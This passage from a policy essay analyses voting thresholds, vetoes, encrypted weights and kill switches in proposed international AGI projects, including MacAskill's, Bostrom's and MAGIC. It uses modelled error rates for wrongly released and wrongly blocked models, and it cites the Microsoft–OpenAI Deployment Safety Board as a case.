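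Voting power would be proportional to shares in the project. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", broadly those that have neither trained frontier models without permission nor attacked a member. Later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could own shares but could not vote.

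A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include publishing a model's weights, deploying a model and setting its alignment targets, which are the basic values and rules that developers train it to follow. The draft treaty adds several others, such as choosing the company that builds the AI and amending the treaty.

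Individual training runs are not on the list. A member would need the project's approval to train its own model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and a supermajority would have to agree on a general policy for scaling up safely. Within that policy, the United States could apparently approve each run by itself. MacAskill wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He concedes that this would bring AGI sooner, but he accepts the speedup because a project far ahead of its rivals could slow down at dangerous moments. The proposal therefore restricts release much more tightly than scaling up.

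### Who could block a release

The United States could block a release alone, since everyone else together would hold only 48% of the votes. Any four of the other eight founders could also block one, because that would leave only five founders in favour, but three could not do so by numbers alone.

The vote-share condition can give each founder a veto over a release. If the eight smaller founders hold equal shares, the United States and five of them would have 61.4% of the votes and would need another 5.3 points from countries that joined later. The United States and seven of them would have 65.1%, still slightly short. If no later member supported the release, all nine founders would therefore have to agree.

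The condition could also be very weak. Before the project sells the last 23% of its shares, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 points already allocated, or 67.5%. If the treaty counted only those points, the United States would have two thirds of the votes on its own, and only the need for six founders would restrain it. MacAskill's summary includes the six-founder requirement, but the draft treaty includes only the two-thirds requirement. Anyone adopting the text would need to settle this, since it decides whether one country could publish the weights.

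The next table applies the running example, in which each member is right 84% of the time, to the nine founders. The rows leave out vote shares, except for the American veto.

| Who must agree to a release | Harmful models released | Good models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 16% | 16% |
| Any five founders | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Any six founders | 0.09% | 4% |
| The United States and any five others | 0.06% | 18% |
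| All nine founders | under 0.0001% | 79% |

A threshold of six is the best rule for these nine judges if a wrong release is between about 5 and 149 times as bad as a wrong block. Unanimity becomes the best rule only when a wrong release is about 118,000 times as bad. MacAskill's threshold therefore suits a group that is quite worried about release but still expects some dissenters to be mistaken.

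The American veto is harder to justify as a safeguard against honest mistakes, because it barely reduces wrong releases and more than quadruples wrong blocks. MacAskill defends it on other grounds. He gives the United States a majority of the shares because he thinks it would not join otherwise, and he adds the supermajority requirement to stop any one country from controlling superintelligence. Both reasons concern private interests and power, and they would apply even if every founder judged every model perfectly.

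### Locks and kill switches

A government that already has the weights could ignore a vote. MacAskill therefore wants the project to encrypt them, if this is technically feasible, and give each founder part of the key. Unlocking the weights would take six founders, so any four could keep them locked, even if the United States had taken over the data centres. But six of the other founders could also unlock the weights without the United States, even though they would have no right to publish them.

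Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If each leader could use a switch alone, as seems to be intended, one founder could stop the project, while releasing a model would take at least six.

MacAskill intends the switches as protection against the United States seizing the project once it has built AGI. But a founder could also use one because it thought the work was dangerous or wanted a concession. If all nine founders stopped whatever they judged harmful, at least one would stop a good piece of work 79% of the time. The proposal does not specify who may restart the data centres afterwards. Unless the treaty limited repeated use, a founder that lost the vote on restarting could press the switch again, so the project would run only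 while all nine tolerated it.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) describes a less drastic version. Each of several countries would hold a cryptographic key and use it to send regular signals to the data centres, which would keep running as long as enough signals arrived. Bostrom calls this "fractional veto power", and gives the example of a system that any two thirds of the countries could halt but no single one could. With nine countries, the data centres would need at least four signals to keep running. Wrong stops in the running example would fall from 79% to 0.09%, but harmful work would continue 4% of the time.

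Neither kind of switch can recall weights that someone has published or stolen, so the split key protects better against a wrong release. A switch is useful against a dangerous training run or a hosted model.

### Designs without a vote on release

The shared switch is a side detail in Bostrom's paper. He mainly proposes that one or more companies with shareholders from all over the world should develop AGI under rules set by each company's home government. He describes this as close to how things already work, and sees an advantage in not having to create a new international body in a hurry.

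Foreign governments could buy shares and vote them, but Bostrom gives them no separate vote on releasing a model. The shares might also carry unequal votes. In his illustration, the three classes of shares carry one, ten and 1,000 votes each. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, that 1% would control 91% of the votes. A country could therefore own a large part of the company and have almost no say over its releases.

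The host government could block a product or shut down development until the company met government safety standards. Bostrom calls this "a kind of dual veto", since neither the company nor the government could go ahead without the other. If both judged as well as a single founder in the table, they would release 2.5% of harmful models and block 29% of good ones. The company's veto offers less protection when there are several companies under the same government because, as Bostrom points out, when one turns down a profitable but harmful product, another may offer it instead.

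Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a far more restrictive arrangement in which a single secure institution would do all the world's advanced AI research. Its member states would forbid anyone else to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of MacAskill's limit. The institution's researchers would begin with models no more capable than existing ones. If they couldn't prove these safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence.

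Hausenloy and colleagues thus choose a default but no voting rule. *Taking control* (2023), a related paper by Miotti and Akash Wasil, would let work go ahead once world leaders and AI experts had found it safe and beneficial, but it doesn't specify how many of them must agree. The number matters a great deal, because requiring all nine judges to approve would block 79% of good models, while requiring only a majority of them would block 0.7%. If each judge voted yes only when their estimate was at least +1, even a majority vote would block half of the models whose true value was +1. A high standard of proof could therefore make a project about as restrictive under majority voting as it would be with a veto.

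Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) wrote *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* for "bridge powers", countries with plenty of researchers and some computing power that can't keep up with the United States or China alone. They propose a joint project to keep these countries from depending on foreign AI. They want its appointed leaders to act quickly under the members' oversight, and warn against the "lengthy consensus processes" that slowed some earlier partnerships. The founders would choose whether to license their models, run them centrally or publish the weights, but the blueprint sets no voting threshold for that choice.

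They also suggest that a partnership would share its technology more widely than a single state, because members with different strategic interests would find it hard to keep withholding it. That is plausible if a majority, or any single member, can release a model. Under a unanimity rule, a partnership would share less widely than a single state, because each new member could block a release.

The blueprint would also add a frontier developer instead of merging existing ones. In the original model, adding a sixth capable actor to five raises the chance of a wrong release from 58% to 65%. A good voting rule inside the new project would limit the increase, but couldn't bring the risk below the 58% from the five developers outside it.

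### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI have already run a joint approval process for AI models. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that the two companies had set up the procedures of their Deployment Safety Board in 2021. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a joint review before a model's first release, and used the process for several models, including GPT-4.

The board doesn't seem to have stopped Microsoft from acting alone. According to a *New York Times* story carried by the NZ Herald in June 2024, Microsoft quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had heard that Microsoft didn't get the board's approval first. He said that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the board, rarely seemed to slow anything down.

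Microsoft denied this at the time, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* But in April 2026 a *New Yorker* investigation, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, supported Kokotajlo's account. According to Madhyamam Online's summary of the investigation, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI had advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance.

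If that is right, the problem was enforcement. Microsoft had the model and the search engine, so it could start the test whatever the board decided. A split key like the one MacAskill proposes would have required OpenAI's cooperation, though it would be awkward for two companies that both run the model every day.

Requiring everyone's consent also protects outsiders poorly when every member of the board stands to profit from a release, as both companies did. A lock wouldn't fix this weakness. Two reviewers who care only about the common good would both approve a harmful model with V = −1 about 2.5% of the time. If each expected a private gain of 1 from the release, they would both approve it 25% of the time.

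### Vetoes only for irreversible steps

An AI project could limit the veto to steps it can't reverse, such as publishing weights. It would then block far fewer good proposals. Suppose the nine founders consider ten good proposals a year, one of which is to publish a model's weights. If every proposal needed all nine votes, they would block about eight of the ten. If only publishing the weights needed all nine votes and the rest needed a majority, they would block fewer than one on average.

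A looser rule for reversible steps would let more of the harmful ones go ahead, 0.7% instead of almost none, and each would do some damage before the project withdrew it. MacAskill's proposal requires the same supermajority for hosted deployment, which is reversible, as for the release of weights. If he relaxed the rule for hosted deployment, he would have to require a majority of founders, because a simple majority of votes would let the United States decide alone.

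Members would also argue about which steps are reversible. If a majority could decide this case by case, it could avoid any veto by calling a step reversible. If the decision needed everyone's agreement, a single member could extend its veto to any step by refusing to call it reversible. A short list of irreversible steps in the treaty would avoid both problems, but would need updating as AI changes. The list should probably include giving a partner a copy of the weights, as well as publishing them.

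### Vetoes that expire

Intelsat's original voting rules made some decisions harder to block after a delay. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that under the first agreements, signed in 1964, the United States had about 60% of the votes. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of members with another 12.5%, which meant at least some Europeans. For decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and satellites, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days.

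Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch for two months but not block it, and the United States always needed allies. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously. The time limit may have encouraged them to compromise, although the voting record alone can't show this.

A similar rule for AI could make a veto harder to maintain the longer it lasts. Suppose one founder can delay a release for six months, two can extend the delay to a year, and from then on it takes four. If the founders never change their minds, the running example gives these results:

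| Time after the proposal | Founders needed to keep blocking | Good models still blocked | Harmful models released |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six months | 1 | 79% | under 0.0001% |
| Six months to a year | 2 | 43% | 0.0003% |
| After a year | 4 | 4% | 0.09% |

A lone doubter thus gets time to run more tests and persuade others, but can't block a good model permanently. The final error rates are the same as for a threshold of six votes, but the delay is a considerable drawback because most good models would arrive at least six months late. Open-weight developers outside the project might also match a model within two to seven months. If so, the first delay would use up most of the time that any veto could gain.

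The rule also gives supporters a reason to wait out the delay instead of answering the objection. A founder that uses its veto should therefore get access to the model and enough computing power to test it during that time.

### Published reasons

If members have to explain their vetoes, the others can learn from their reasoning. If the nine founders pooled their estimates completely, they would wrongly release a model with V = −1, or wrongly block one with V = +1, only about 0.1% of the time. Real explanations wouldn't achieve that, because much of a judgement is hard to put into words, but even partial sharing would reduce both errors.

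Published reasons also leave a record. An honest founder in the running example opposes a good model 16% of the time. If ten models turned out to be good and one founder had opposed eight of them, the chance of this through independent errors would be about 1 in 75,000. The founder might be protecting an industry at home or might just be far too cautious. Either way, the others would have reason to give its next objection less weight.

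The main drawback of requiring a founder to publish its reasons for a veto is that some reasons, such as a new route to a pathogen, are too dangerous to publish. The founder could explain such a finding in confidence to a small group of specialists from the other founding countries, and publish only the type of risk and how serious the group considered it. Requiring reasons also favors members with good lawyers and large technical staffs. A small country with a sound but vague worry might not use its veto, which would make wrong releases somewhat more likely.

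### Overriding a veto

Letting a large majority override a veto reduces wrong blocks and takes away most of a holdout's bargaining power. But if the members vote only once, this is equivalent to lowering the voting threshold. If eight of the nine founders can override a veto, release requires eight votes, a rule that would block 43% of good models in the running example, compared with 79% under unanimity. If seven could override it, the rule would block 16%.

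Allowing members to override a veto differs from lowering the voting threshold only if the override comes later, after the other members have examined the objection. The delay matters most when one member has found nearly conclusive evidence of danger that the others missed. An immediate override would discard that evidence. Waiting a month for a second vote would give the others time to repeat the tests, and if they still disagreed, the dissenter would more likely be wrong.

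In MacAskill's proposal, the most useful override would be one that applied to the United States. If any six founders could release a model over American objections, wrong blocks would fall from 18% to 4%, and wrong releases would rise only from 0.06% to 0.09%. This is also the override the United States would be least likely to agree to. The project couldn't work without American chips, money and companies, so its founders would probably have to accept the extra wrong blocks.

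### A separate veto option

Bouton and colleagues tested a ballot with yes, no and veto as separate choices. This ballot would let founders express ordinary doubts without stopping a release. Suppose the project needs five yes votes and no vetoes, and founders veto only if their estimate is below −1.5, meaning they think the model is clearly dangerous. They would release 0.13% of harmful models and block 6% of good ones.

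This is far better than plain unanimity, under which they would block 79% of good models. It is slightly worse on both counts than simply requiring six yes votes, which gives 0.09% and 4%. The separate veto is useful mainly when one founder has near-proof of danger that the others lack, because under the simple rule six yes votes would still release the model.

The ballot works only if founders reserve the veto for such cases, because a founder that vetoed whenever it had doubts would bring back the errors of a unanimity rule.

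### Stopping and restarting

Under Weitzman's asymmetric rule, the share of votes needed to increase something and the share needed to reduce it add up to one. Combined with MacAskill's two-thirds threshold for starting a hosted service, this suggests a one-third threshold for stopping it. If six founders must agree to start the service, three should be able to stop it. The next table compares this with other combinations. The founders review the service every month, judge it afresh each time, and can change its status only at a review.

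| Founders needed to stop | Founders needed to restart | Share of time a good service runs | Share of time a harmful service runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 21% | under 0.0001% |
| 1 | 6 | 55% | 0.09% |
| 3 | 6 | 86% | 0.09% |
| 4 | 6 | 96% | 0.09% |

In the last three rows, the harmful service runs equally rarely whether it takes one founder or four to stop it. At least four of the nine judges will almost always notice the harm, so how often the service runs depends on how hard it is to restart. In this example, a low threshold for stopping therefore gains very little over the long run, and the good service loses a great deal of running time if a single founder can stop it.

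A single founder's veto is more useful in an emergency, which the monthly reviews don't cover. A founder that sees a model breaking into hospital computers shouldn't have to find three others before anyone acts. The project could let any one founder stop a service for three days, and require three founders to keep it off until the next review. If the founder was mistaken, users would then lose the service for three days instead of a month. To prevent a founder from repeating the stop every three days, the treaty could require it to have new evidence or a second founder's support before stopping the same service again.

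If founders don't change their minds between reviews, a stop backed by exactly three of them will last only until the other six vote to restart, so the lower threshold is another form of temporary veto.
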